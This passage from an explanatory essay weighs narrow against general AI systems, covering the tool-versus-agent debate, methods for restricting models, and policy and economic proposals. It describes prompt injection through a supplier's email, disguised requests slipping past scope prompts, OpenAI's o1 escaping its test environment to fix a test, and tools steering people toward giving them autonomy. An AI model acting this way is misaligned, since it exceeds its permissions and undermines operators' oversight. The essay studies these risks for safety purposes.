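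A tool-AGI would belong in the bottom left of the table, since Karnofsky wanted to restrict its autonomy but not its breadth. His argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a narrow system to a general one that only gives advice.

Yudkowsky's reply was partly about breadth. A system that finds good plans for any problem can't check every possible plan, so it has to search cleverly. He used Rubik's Cube to show how difficult that can be. Researchers needed decades of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid people at such problems would need to be able to do original research and write its own programs.

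People would often be unable to check its advice, either. If it claimed that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, they might have to take that on trust. Requiring it to give explanations that people accept creates a new problem, because it then has to predict how its words will affect them. A system scored on the accuracy of its forecasts could give a patient a hopeless prognosis that comes true because the patient gives up treatment. One commenter in the discussion of tools and agents objected that designers could separate choosing an answer from choosing how to present it, and that manipulation would appear only if someone programmed it in. Reinforcement learning from users' approval makes that separation hard to maintain, since a single score rewards both the answer and its presentation.

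This part of Yudkowsky's reply applies to systems with wide knowledge and great skill, even if they never act. It hardly applies to Google Maps, which has no model of its user's hopes and fears. Another part is only about autonomy. Karnofsky had claimed that practically all software can run as a tool, and Yudkowsky answered that cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots move and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone. These examples are all narrow systems, so they show that people readily let machines act without approving each step, but not that people want generality.

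In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, suggests how a tool might become an agent. He imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person has, so for almost any goal, the best plan could be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without being explicit, by leading people to consult the system constantly and always follow its advice.

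A commenter replied that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that keeps going. Armstrong answered that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" could still suggest a plan that creates an agent. He conceded that his example was a toy and that the real question was how far it generalises. People would still have to carry out the plan.

Armstrong's conclusion about autonomy applies only to a system broad enough to recommend more autonomy for itself. A route finder can only choose among routes, so it can't suggest that it be given control of the car. The factory's narrow model can't recommend a bigger role for itself either, because it can only output orders. A general assistant handling the winter order could sensibly suggest that the manager stop approving small purchases, since her approvals cause delays.

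Gwern argues that agents will be more profitable than tools and perform better. Tools have to wait for human approval, and by Amdahl's law that wait limits how much is gained by speeding up everything else. Agents also perform better, in his view, because a system learns better if it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which experiments to try. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that had never come up in human games.

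He adds a short proof that an agent can never perform worse than a tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and it ignores the consequences of the mistakes the agent makes while learning. It also treats very different actions alike. A model that predicts bearing failures would learn faster if it could ask a mechanic to inspect the bearing it was least sure about, but it could do this without permission to stop the production line.

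Both of Gwern's arguments are about autonomy, not generality. AlphaGo chose its own moves and training games, but it only played Go. If Gwern is right, a developer who avoids general systems will still face pressure to let narrow ones act without approval.

A newer argument connects the two properties. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their developers want that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. But o1 is a general model that could recognise the fault and had enough knowledge of computers to fix it. Chess engines have become much stronger over several decades, yet when the clock or the board is faulty, they still just pick a move.

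## Can a general model be restricted to one function?

A factory that rents a general model because it is cheap may still want the safety of a narrow one, so it could confine the model to ordering parts. The factory or the model's developer can limit which requests the model answers, which abilities it has, or what its output can affect. The car dealership whose chatbot wrote Python programs had given it instructions. This is the easiest method, but it leaves all of the model's abilities in place.

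### Instructions and topic filters

Developers usually put a model's instructions in a system prompt, which is text the model receives before each conversation. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well such prompts confine a model to one job. They gave each of 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 21 single-purpose roles, such as medical scheduling. Every prompt described the role, listed what the model should and shouldn't do, and supplied a standard reply to off-topic requests. They then asked 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, first plainly and then rewritten to look like part of the job.

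In English, the largest model, Qwen-3 with 235 billion parameters, accepted 99% of legitimate requests and refused 99% of the plain off-topic questions, but only 29% of the disguised ones. On average, Qwen-3, Llama-3.3 (70B) and Gemma-3 (27B) failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper gives the figure for disguised questions as 70.72%, but its detailed results show that this is the difference between the two rates.) A Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also 27% of the legitimate requests.

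Lei and colleagues argue that if a model answers a forbidden but harmless question, it has lost control and can't be trusted with more important rules. That may go too far, because a model could treat answering an exam question as a trivial lapse and still refuse to open a forbidden payroll folder. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at following prompts that restrict them to one function.

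A topic filter is a separate program that checks each request and blocks unrelated ones. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tested a filter that uses the model's internal activations. In one test, the permitted jobs were mathematics and working out the results of simple programs. The filter blocked 93% of off-topic requests of kinds not included in its training, while instructions alone blocked 28%. When the permitted jobs were six kinds of language task, the figures were 91% and 42%.

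The filter also blocked 4% of the permitted requests in the mathematics test and 19% in the language test. If the factory's staff sent forty permitted requests a day, the filter would wrongly block one or two of them at the mathematics rate and about eight at the language rate.

### Training a model to decline

Instead of adding a filter, a developer can fine-tune the model to decline off-topic requests. Yunis and colleagues used up to 2,048 permitted requests with correct answers and an equal number of off-topic requests, each with the answer "I cannot answer that." The fine-tuned model declined 95% of off-topic requests in the language test and 99% in the mathematics test when they were of kinds included in its training. When they were of other kinds, it declined only 28% and 52%. It had apparently learned to recognise certain off-topic tasks rather than the limits of its permitted function.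 Training on a wider variety of off-topic requests helped.

After fine-tuning, the model also declined at most 1% of permitted requests, and its score on the permitted language tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.46. A developer would therefore have reason to fine-tune the model for the job even without needing to restrict it.

The researchers also tried "circuit breakers", a method that other researchers had designed to block dangerous requests. It compares the model's activations before and after training. For permitted requests, training penalises any change. For off-topic ones, it penalises

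max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′))

where *h* stands for the original activations and *h*′ for the new ones. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the activations for off-topic requests away from their old direction until the model can no longer produce a sensible answer. This stopped 79% of unfamiliar off-topic requests in the language test and 96% in the mathematics test. It was much harder to tune than ordinary fine-tuning, and small changes in the length of training could alter the results a great deal.

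Any of these rates may be good enough for a factory that only wants to stop its staff from using the assistant to write poems. But a model that declines to write computer code may still be able to write it, and declining off-topic requests doesn't prevent a model from misbehaving while doing its assigned job.

### Removing abilities from a trained model

Some methods aim at the abilities themselves, although abilities that developers have removed can sometimes be restored. Unlearning uses two sets of examples, one showing what the model should keep and one showing what it should lose. A simple version adjusts the weights to minimise

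*L*<sub>keep</sub> − *L*<sub>lose</sub>

where each *L* is the model's prediction error on one set. Training makes the model better at predicting the text it should keep and worse at predicting the rest. The method is cheap because the developer needs few labelled examples.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that testing only a model's answers can wrongly suggest that training has removed an ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs. When both were trained further on Korean, the bilingual model improved much faster, because it had kept something useful for Korean that its answers did not reveal.

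Distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce an existing one's outputs, made the removal more durable. Lee and colleagues first applied unlearning to a model and then trained a network with random starting weights to imitate it. The new network learned the wanted abilities and mostly failed to pick up the unwanted ones. To save computing power, they also tried damaging the old network instead of replacing it:

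*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

Here *θ* is the list of weights after unlearning, *N* is random noise and *β* sets the strength of the noise. When *α* is 0, the network stays as it was, and when it is 1, only noise remains. The damaged network then learns to imitate the undamaged one. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, but it still needed 60–80% as much computing power. The language experiment used a model with only 100 million parameters.

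Pruning deletes parts of a network, which also makes it smaller and cheaper to run. After their parity experiment, Michaud and colleagues used pruning to narrow Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, to predicting the next token in Python files. They scored each group of weights *g*, such as those belonging to one neuron, by

*s*<sub>*g*</sub> = |Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> · ∂*L*/∂*θ*<sub>*i*</sub>|

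This score estimates how much the prediction error *L* on Python would change if every weight in the group were zero. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring groups, then trained the rest of the model on more Python files to repair the damage.

For comparison, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on Python from scratch and distilled others from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The pruned networks needed far less new data than either kind to reach a given error at a given size. The comparison doesn't count the training of the original general model, which is reasonable for a developer who already has one. The researchers call the result tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each size of model.

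They also deleted parts at random. After a moderate amount of retraining, these networks did about as well as the carefully pruned ones. If some neurons had handled Python and others poetry, random deletion should have done more harm. The result suggests that the skills overlap and are spread across the network, though a better scoring method might still find a way to separate them.

Their small parity networks had the same problem. After pruning a network as far as possible while keeping one task, the researchers could often recover part of another task they had meant to remove. They solved this problem in the parity networks with extra training that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero before pruning. On Llama, that training seemed less efficient than pruning and retraining.

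Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned Llama networks only on Python, so they showed how to make a smaller model that predicts Python well, but not that it had lost its other abilities. The model would probably have to keep some general language skill anyway, because programmers write comments in English.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also stop an ability from forming by leaving the relevant text out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They used a keyword list to flag documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training,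 and the researchers put back those it classified as harmless. This review took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. When the filtered models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored no better than chance on the weapons-related questions. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

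But when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. A filtered model connected to a search engine might therefore look up information it did not learn in training.

Removing a whole document over a few sentences wastes useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens instead. For example, if a travel article mentioned the dose of a malaria tablet, they would hide the medical words and keep the rest. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

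The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had an effect equivalent to only about a thirtyfold cut in computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but had no measurable effect on other sciences. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for still larger models, although the largest one tested, at 1.8 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

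Every filter depends on how well the developer can label the text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) illustrates this with a model trained on Wikipedia. Removing only the articles labelled "biology" leaves in the biology found in other articles, but also removing medicine, chemistry and earth science loses a lot of useful knowledge. The paper's alternative is to steer what the model learns about biology into certain weights during training and then erase those weights. At any given level of general performance, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did.

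A developer with many kinds of customer would also need a separate filtered model for each combination of abilities. To avoid this, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). When the network trains on virology, for instance, the virology module always changes, but the shared weights change only some of the time. The developer can later switch the module off for customers who don't need virology.

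The researchers tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, and its four modules can each be switched on or off, giving 16 combinations. The method also worked better than filtering when the labels were poor. When the researchers labelled only half the text, the modular method left as much knowledge of the subjects it was meant to remove as 60% of the normal training would have produced, compared with 85% for filtering.

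A developer could in principle use such modules to rent the factory a model without virology or cybersecurity abilities, and still spread the cost of training over all its customers. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also warn that abilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method. Repairing software and attacking it are probably two such abilities.

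These filtering studies all removed a few chosen subjects and left a general model. Keeping only purchasing would be much harder. If a developer removed everything that didn't look like purchasing, the model would have little text to learn from and might not learn simple skills the job depends on. A filter also couldn't single out planning, because planning isn't a subject, and the assistant needs it for its job anyway.

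### Restricting what the model can affect

The factory can't filter the training data of a model it rents, but it can decide what the model can access. It might give the model an account that can only read the stock database and place orders up to a monthly limit. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so clever wording in a request can't change them. The model keeps all its abilities, but it can't use most of them to affect anything outside the conversation.

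The protection can fail if the software or its settings are wrong, as happened with the configuration error in Anthropic's security exercises. An approved action can also do harm if the model chooses it for a bad reason.

| Method | What it removes or limits | Cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Some off-topic answers | Very low | Weak against disguised requests |
| Topic filter | Most off-topic requests | An extra check on every request, and some wrongly blocked requests | Fairly good on unfamiliar topics |
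| Training to decline | Off-topic answers | A few thousand examples at most, plus fine-tuning | Good on practised topics, uneven on others |
| Unlearning | Visible signs of an ability, and sometimes little more | Low | Often poor |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Most of the unwanted ability | 60–80% of the computing power for retraining, in Lee and colleagues' tests | Close to that of data filtering in small models |
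| Pruning and retraining | Parts of the network, with unknown effects on other abilities | Moderate, if a general model already exists | Unknown |
| Data filtering | Knowledge that depends on the missing text | A new training run, and some loss in neighbouring subjects | The best of the methods that target abilities, but the model can use information it receives later |
| Restricted permissions | Effects outside the approved list | Engineering work, and less help with unforeseen cases | Lasts as long as the software and its settings are correct |

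### A general interpreter with a narrow executor

The factory can go further and never let the general model act directly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls one such design an action selector. The general model translates a request into commands from a fixed list, and ordinary software carries them out.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. A supplier's email, for example, might contain a line telling the assistant to order 5,000 seals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably protect against this, so they propose agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks.

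*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) divides the process into three steps: propose, decide and execute. The model proposes a command, and a program with fixed rules decides by calculating

*σ*(command, details, context) = allow or deny

where the context includes such things as who made the request. If the answer is "allow", other software executes the command. The factory's list might contain four commands:

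| Command | Rule for allowing it |
|---|---|
| Order a part (part, quantity, supplier) | Approved supplier, no more than three months' use, and total orders within the monthly budget |
| Change a reorder point (part, new number) | No more than double the present number |
| Ask for a quote (part, quantity, supplier) | Approved supplier |
| Pass the case to the clerk (part, reason code) | Always allowed |

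Suppose the manager writes "keep the line running this winter". The general model reads her message, the stock records and the usual delivery times. It works out that snow could stretch bearing deliveries from three weeks to six, and proposes raising the bearings' reorder point from 50 to 90. The checking program allows this because 90 is less than double 50. From then on, a simple program orders bearings whenever the stock falls below 90. Even if deliveries take six weeks, the chance of running out is now less than 1%. The manager benefits from the model's general knowledge, although the program that places the orders uses no information about the weather.

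The model might still be able to write malicious code or invent a false identity, but no command on the list would let it use those abilities. The factory can also test the checking program on every possible order for a given budget, because 500 parts, ten suppliers and quantities up to 200 make only a million combinations.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* states that if every action has to pass the check, the check follows fixed rules correctly, and no language model takes part in it, then nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action. This guarantee covers only whether an action is authorised, so the model could still misread the manager's message and order forty seals that nobody needs.

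The rules can also have gaps. A limit on each order wouldn't stop the model from splitting a large purchase into smaller ones. A limit on the month's total prevents this, but someone has to think of it. The factory still has to write an incomplete contract, though a much shorter one, because it covers four commands instead of everything a general model might do. The list also leaves out free text, because a model that could write its own messages to the clerk could mislead her or talk her into approving something.

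The design gives up a good deal of usefulness, because the model in a strict action selector never sees the results of its commands. If a supplier replies that it has only 20 of the 60 bearings, the model can't look for the other 40 elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a looser design, in which the model fixes a plan before it reads any outside material. It could plan to request three quotes and then order from the cheapest supplier. A dishonest supplier could still send a false price, but couldn't add a new step to the plan.

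Another of their designs uses two models. One reads suppliers' emails but can't act, while the other can act but never sees the emails. Ordinary software passes only simple facts between them, such as a delivery date. Like Drexler's separate services, this design would lose details that nobody planned for.

The factory loses the most in unforeseen cases, which are the reason it wanted a general model. The model may be able to identify a safe replacement for a discontinued seal, but if the new part number isn't in the database, it can only pass the case to the clerk. If one order in ten needed her and took 50 minutes, a factory with forty orders a day would still need more than three hours of her time each day. The factory could save some of that time by adding a command that approves new suppliers, but then a forged email might get a fraudulent supplier approved.

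## What would it take, and cost, to keep to narrow systems?

A developer that sells only narrow systems will probably lose customers to rivals that sell general ones. Competition can therefore push every developer towards general systems, even if they would all be better off if none of them sold one.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between selling narrow systems and a general one. Suppose also that each general system on the market costs each developer $2 billion a year in accidents, extra security and lost public trust. The table gives invented yearly profits after these costs, in billions of dollars, with A's first.

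| | B sells narrow systems | B sells a general system |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells narrow systems** | 6, 6 | 1, 10 |
| **A sells a general system** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B sells narrow systems, A earns 10 with a general system and 6 without one. If B sells a general system, A earns 4 with one and 1 without. A general system is therefore A's better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both sell general systems and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had sold narrow ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, acknowledges a similar problem in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), where he writes that developers of less safe systems may be able to work faster and more freely.

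The result depends on several assumptions. The general system has to win customers, which it wouldn't do in a market like predicting ad clicks, where narrow systems are much cheaper to run. The shared losses also have to be large. If each general system cost each developer only $0.5 billion, both would earn $7 billion by selling general systems, and neither would want both to hold back, though the public might.

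The table also assumes that the developers choose only once. If they compete year after year, A could sell narrow systems for as long as B does, and switch to general ones for good if B breaks the arrangement. B would then gain $4 billion in the first year and lose $2 billion in every later year, so it would profit from a breach only if it valued a dollar next year at less than about 67 cents today. But this threat works only if A can detect the breach, and a general model with restrictive instructions can look like a narrow product from outside. A developer that expects a short lead to become permanent also has little reason to worry about losses in later years.

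### Changing the payoffs

A government could make developers pay for the harm their general systems do to other people. If this liability costs the seller of a general system more than $4 billion a year on average, narrow systems become the better choice whatever the other developer does. If it costs $3.5 billion, a developer earns $6.5 billion as the only seller of a general system but $0.5 billion if both sell one, so the likely result is one general system with no competitor.

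Suppose a general system has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected liability is $5 billion a year, enough to change the choice. But a company with $200 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is $2 billion a year, and both developers would again sell general systems. Liability therefore deters developers least when the potential disaster is largest.

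A regulator could instead refuse to license general systems. If only A's country does so, A earns 1 and B earns 10, so A's government has a strong reason to want an agreement with B's.

Buyers could also change the result by paying more for narrow systems, but in this example they would have to pay each developer more than $4 billion extra a year. Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities of the public want slower and more careful AI development, yet general chatbots remain very popular. A buyer such as the factory has little reason to pay extra to avoid a risk that falls mostly on other people.

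### Aguirre's limits on autonomous general systems

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes liability, licensing and limits on computation. The strictest rules would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The law would treat operating one as "abnormally dangerous", as it treats handling explosives. The developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken every precaution, and grossly negligent executives would be personally liable.

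A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. It would submit a documented argument for this, called a safety case, to a government agency or an approved auditor. Ordinary liability for negligence would still apply.

Licensing requirements would depend on the same three properties. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, a driverless car only in autonomy and GPT-4 only in generality, so their developers would need no permission to train them but might need a safety case before release. MuZero is strong in both generality and intelligence, so its developer would have to register the training and pass independent audits. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began. By these criteria, a programming agent that works unattended on a wide range of projects would probably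 belong in the strictest group.

Aguirre defines a narrow system as one with a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that it is "specifically designed and trained for". The word "trained" excludes a general model merely instructed to order parts. A model trained from scratch on the factory's stock records would qualify. A general model fine-tuned on purchasing is a harder case, because the developer would have to show that its other abilities were gone. Filtering the original training data might make that easier.

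Aguirre's definition requires a passive system to have very little ability to act, even after "modest modification". Few of today's chatbots would qualify, since developers can easily turn them into agents. Aguirre also recognises that some narrow systems are dangerous, and suggests that an expert virology system should get stricter treatment even if it is narrow and passive.

### Limits on computation

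The rules on narrowness require judgement, so Aguirre backs them up with limits on computation, which an inspector can measure. He would prohibit any model that takes more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train, and would limit the speed at which a system runs to 10²⁰ operations a second. When he published the proposal in March 2025, no known model had reached the training limit.

Enforcement would rely on the few companies that make advanced chips. One firm, ASML, builds the machines needed to print them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Chips could carry hardware that measures their use and stops them when a licence runs out. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres from the sender, because the signal can't travel faster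 than light.

A lawmaker who sets such a limit doesn't have to define "narrow". AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so most narrow systems would be far below the limit. But a modest general system would be below it too. Aguirre accepts that limits on computation alone probably won't prevent general systems powerful enough to disrupt society, unless the limits are quite low.

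Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, after five years developers could match a 10²⁷-FLOP model with about 10²⁵ FLOP, a level at which Aguirre would require them only to report their training.

Two draft treaties also base their limits on computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning the development of AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that it would be preferable to limit what a trained system can do, but uses computation because it is an available proxy.

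The 2025 draft also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that exist before the treaty takes effect. Many of their weights are already public, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but they could prevent large modifications. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of purchase orders takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, at roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the factory could keep using and adapting an existing general model. Such a treaty would slow the arrival of more powerful systems without requiring anyone to replace general models with narrow ones.

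A threshold could also prohibit a harmless narrow system that needs a lot of computation, such as a very large weather model. A treaty would need an exemption for such systems, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. A developer could easily describe a general model as a weather service, and no finite set of tests can show that the model has no other abilities. Training data would be better evidence, because a network trained only on temperatures and pressures can't write computer code. The 2025 draft already gives monitoring staff restricted access to the training data of the runs they supervise.

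This check is harder when one model has learned from another. A small purchasing model may have learned from the outputs of a large general one, so its own training files don't show everything that went into it. Aguirre would count the larger model's training computation as part of the smaller model's total.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes keeping AI systems general but removing their agency. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system needs intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals to escape human control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have great intelligence in many fields but no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities.

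It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. For a question *X*, the probability of an answer *Y* would be

P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> P(*T* | data) · P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

where *T* runs over the theories. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody could calculate the sum over every possible theory, so the researchers would train a neural network to approximate it.

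The factory could use such a system to check its ordering agent. Suppose the agent wants to pay a new supplier in advance. The supplier's records fit an honest small firm and a fraud equally well. The chance of losing the money is 2% if the firm is honest and 80% if it is a fraud, so the Scientist AI would estimate the risk at 41%. If the factory accepts a risk of at most 5%, its software would block the payment. A network trained in the usual way might consider only the honest explanation and estimate the risk at 2%.

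It is difficult to keep such a system from becoming an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, then use ordinary software to carry out the answers. Even without becoming an agent, it could help someone design a biological weapon. They suggest using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but add that technical measures aren't enough without laws and treaties.

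They also think narrow agents, such as driverless cars, might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough. A developer could train them on a limited dataset for one task and restrict their actions to that field. They don't say when a dataset or a task becomes too broad, and they warn that several narrow agents could work together in harmful ways.

Scientist AI was still a research plan in 2025. The methods it would build on had worked only for short theories in particular fields, and the researchers had not yet shown that those methods would work at the scale of the largest models. In the short term, they planned to fine-tune an existing general model to serve as the safety check.

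### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence", a company's stated aim, resembles Acemoglu's call for models built for particular fields. He wants very capable systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real limits on their autonomy. He argues that a series of medical and scientific systems would be easier to contain than one system that keeps improving at everything.

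He uses "domain specific" loosely. One of his examples is plentiful clean energy, which would involve designing batteries, running power grids and researching fusion. Another is a personal companion that would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which could cover nearly anything a person does in a day. He gives no test that an outsider could use to decide whether a system has become too broad.

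Even Suleyman's medical example is hard to classify as narrow or general. He says Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for the best doctors. He calls it an orchestrator, which normally means software that directs other models. The product has one function, but a regulator would also have to examine the abilities of the models it directs.

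Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the announcement as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race to build artificial general intelligence. Suleyman says he rejects the idea of such a race. Both could be true, because a company can sincerely want limits and still need competitive products.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would allow | How to recognise a narrow system |
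|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Models above the computation limits, and unapproved systems strong in all three properties | Narrow, weak or passive systems, with lighter duties | A safety case about the tasks it was designed and trained for |
| Miotti | Systems above an agreed computation threshold | Systems below it, whether narrow or general | Unnecessary if the threshold is the only test |
| Bengio and colleagues | Nothing directly, though they argue against building powerful general agents | Broad systems without goals, and sufficiently limited narrow agents | Limited training data, abilities and actions, with no exact boundary |
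| Suleyman | Nothing outside Microsoft | Capable systems with limited autonomy | No stated test |

### How European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, already has some rules that depend on a system's function and others that depend on its breadth. The rules on function are based on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Sorting job applications, for instance, is a high-risk purpose, but ordering seals is not. A system sold for sorting applications would be high-risk whether it was a narrow program or a general model.

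The Act sets separate duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider sells them. A developer therefore can't avoid these duties by marketing such a model for one job.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to apply the definition. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. But computation is a first indication, and the final decision depends on what the model can do. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose because it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks.

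Suppose the factory's personnel office finds that the ordering assistant can also rank applicants for a mechanic's job, and starts using it for that. The factory has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so under the Act the factory takes on a provider's duties, which include managing risks, keeping technical documents and arranging human oversight. The original supplier must give the factory the information it needs, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one.

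This rule makes somebody responsible when a general system is used for a new job, but the factory may not realise it has become a provider. A narrow ordering model could not have caused this problem, because it can't read an application.

The Act doesn't require anyone to choose a narrow system. Aguirre thinks it will reduce some risks, but he criticises its exemption for military AI, its weak enforcement against American companies, and its failure to treat artificial general intelligence as an unacceptable risk. In the two-developer example, the Act's duties would change the choice only if they cost the seller of a general system more than the billions it gains.

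### RAND's estimate of the economic cost

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models how much growth a country might give up by restricting AI to assistive tools. It compares a "Tool World", where narrow systems help people but never replace them, with an "Agent World", where AI agents can do any work at least as well as people, act without supervision and multiply as computing power grows. The model assumes that these agents are safe and do what people want.

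Output in Tool World is

*Y* = *K*<sup>*α*</sup>(*AH*)<sup>1−*α*</sup>

and in Agent World it is

*Y* = *K*<sup>*α*</sup>(*A*(*H* + *ωN*))<sup>1−*α*</sup>

where *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of *ω* people, and *α* is 0.35. If agents did as much work as the whole human workforce, output would rise by 57% even with the same capital and technology. Agents also do research, which raises *A*.

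Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, with different values for the uncertain quantities. Average growth was 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% without AI. The median difference between the two worlds was 2.6 percentage points, which is smaller than the difference between the averages. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster, because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

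On average, the Agent World economy was about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy by 2045, but a few runs with explosive growth account for much of this gap. A steady advantage of 3.8 percentage points in annual growth would make an economy about 2.1 times as large after twenty years, and the median advantage would make it about 1.7 times as large.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the cost of keeping to narrow systems, because the two worlds also differ in autonomy and in whether AI can replace workers. A broad system that only gives advice, such as Scientist AI, fits neither world, and neither does a driverless taxi, which is narrow but replaces a driver. The best predictor of the growth gap was the number of agents that a given amount of computing power could support, so the gap largely reflects the assumption that agents can multiply while the human workforce grows slowly.

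Other assumptions also favour agents. Tools enter the production formula only through the research they speed up, so a program that lets a purchasing clerk handle twice as many orders adds nothing directly. The model assumes that a tool raises a researcher's output by 10–90%, while each agent is worth between one and twenty researchers. Sytsma describes the assumed range for agents as highly speculative and presents the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts. If people and AI agents complemented each other instead of being interchangeable, Agent World would probably grow much more slowly.

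The study also calculates that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current economic output to make up for the growth lost until 2045, depending on how much a society dislikes risk. For a society that valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 years of output (an invented figure), Tool World would be worth choosing if it reduced the chance of one by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Counting growth differences after 2045 as well raises the required benefit to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of output, and the required reduction to between 2.4 and 7.7 percentage points.

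### Which benefits need general systems?

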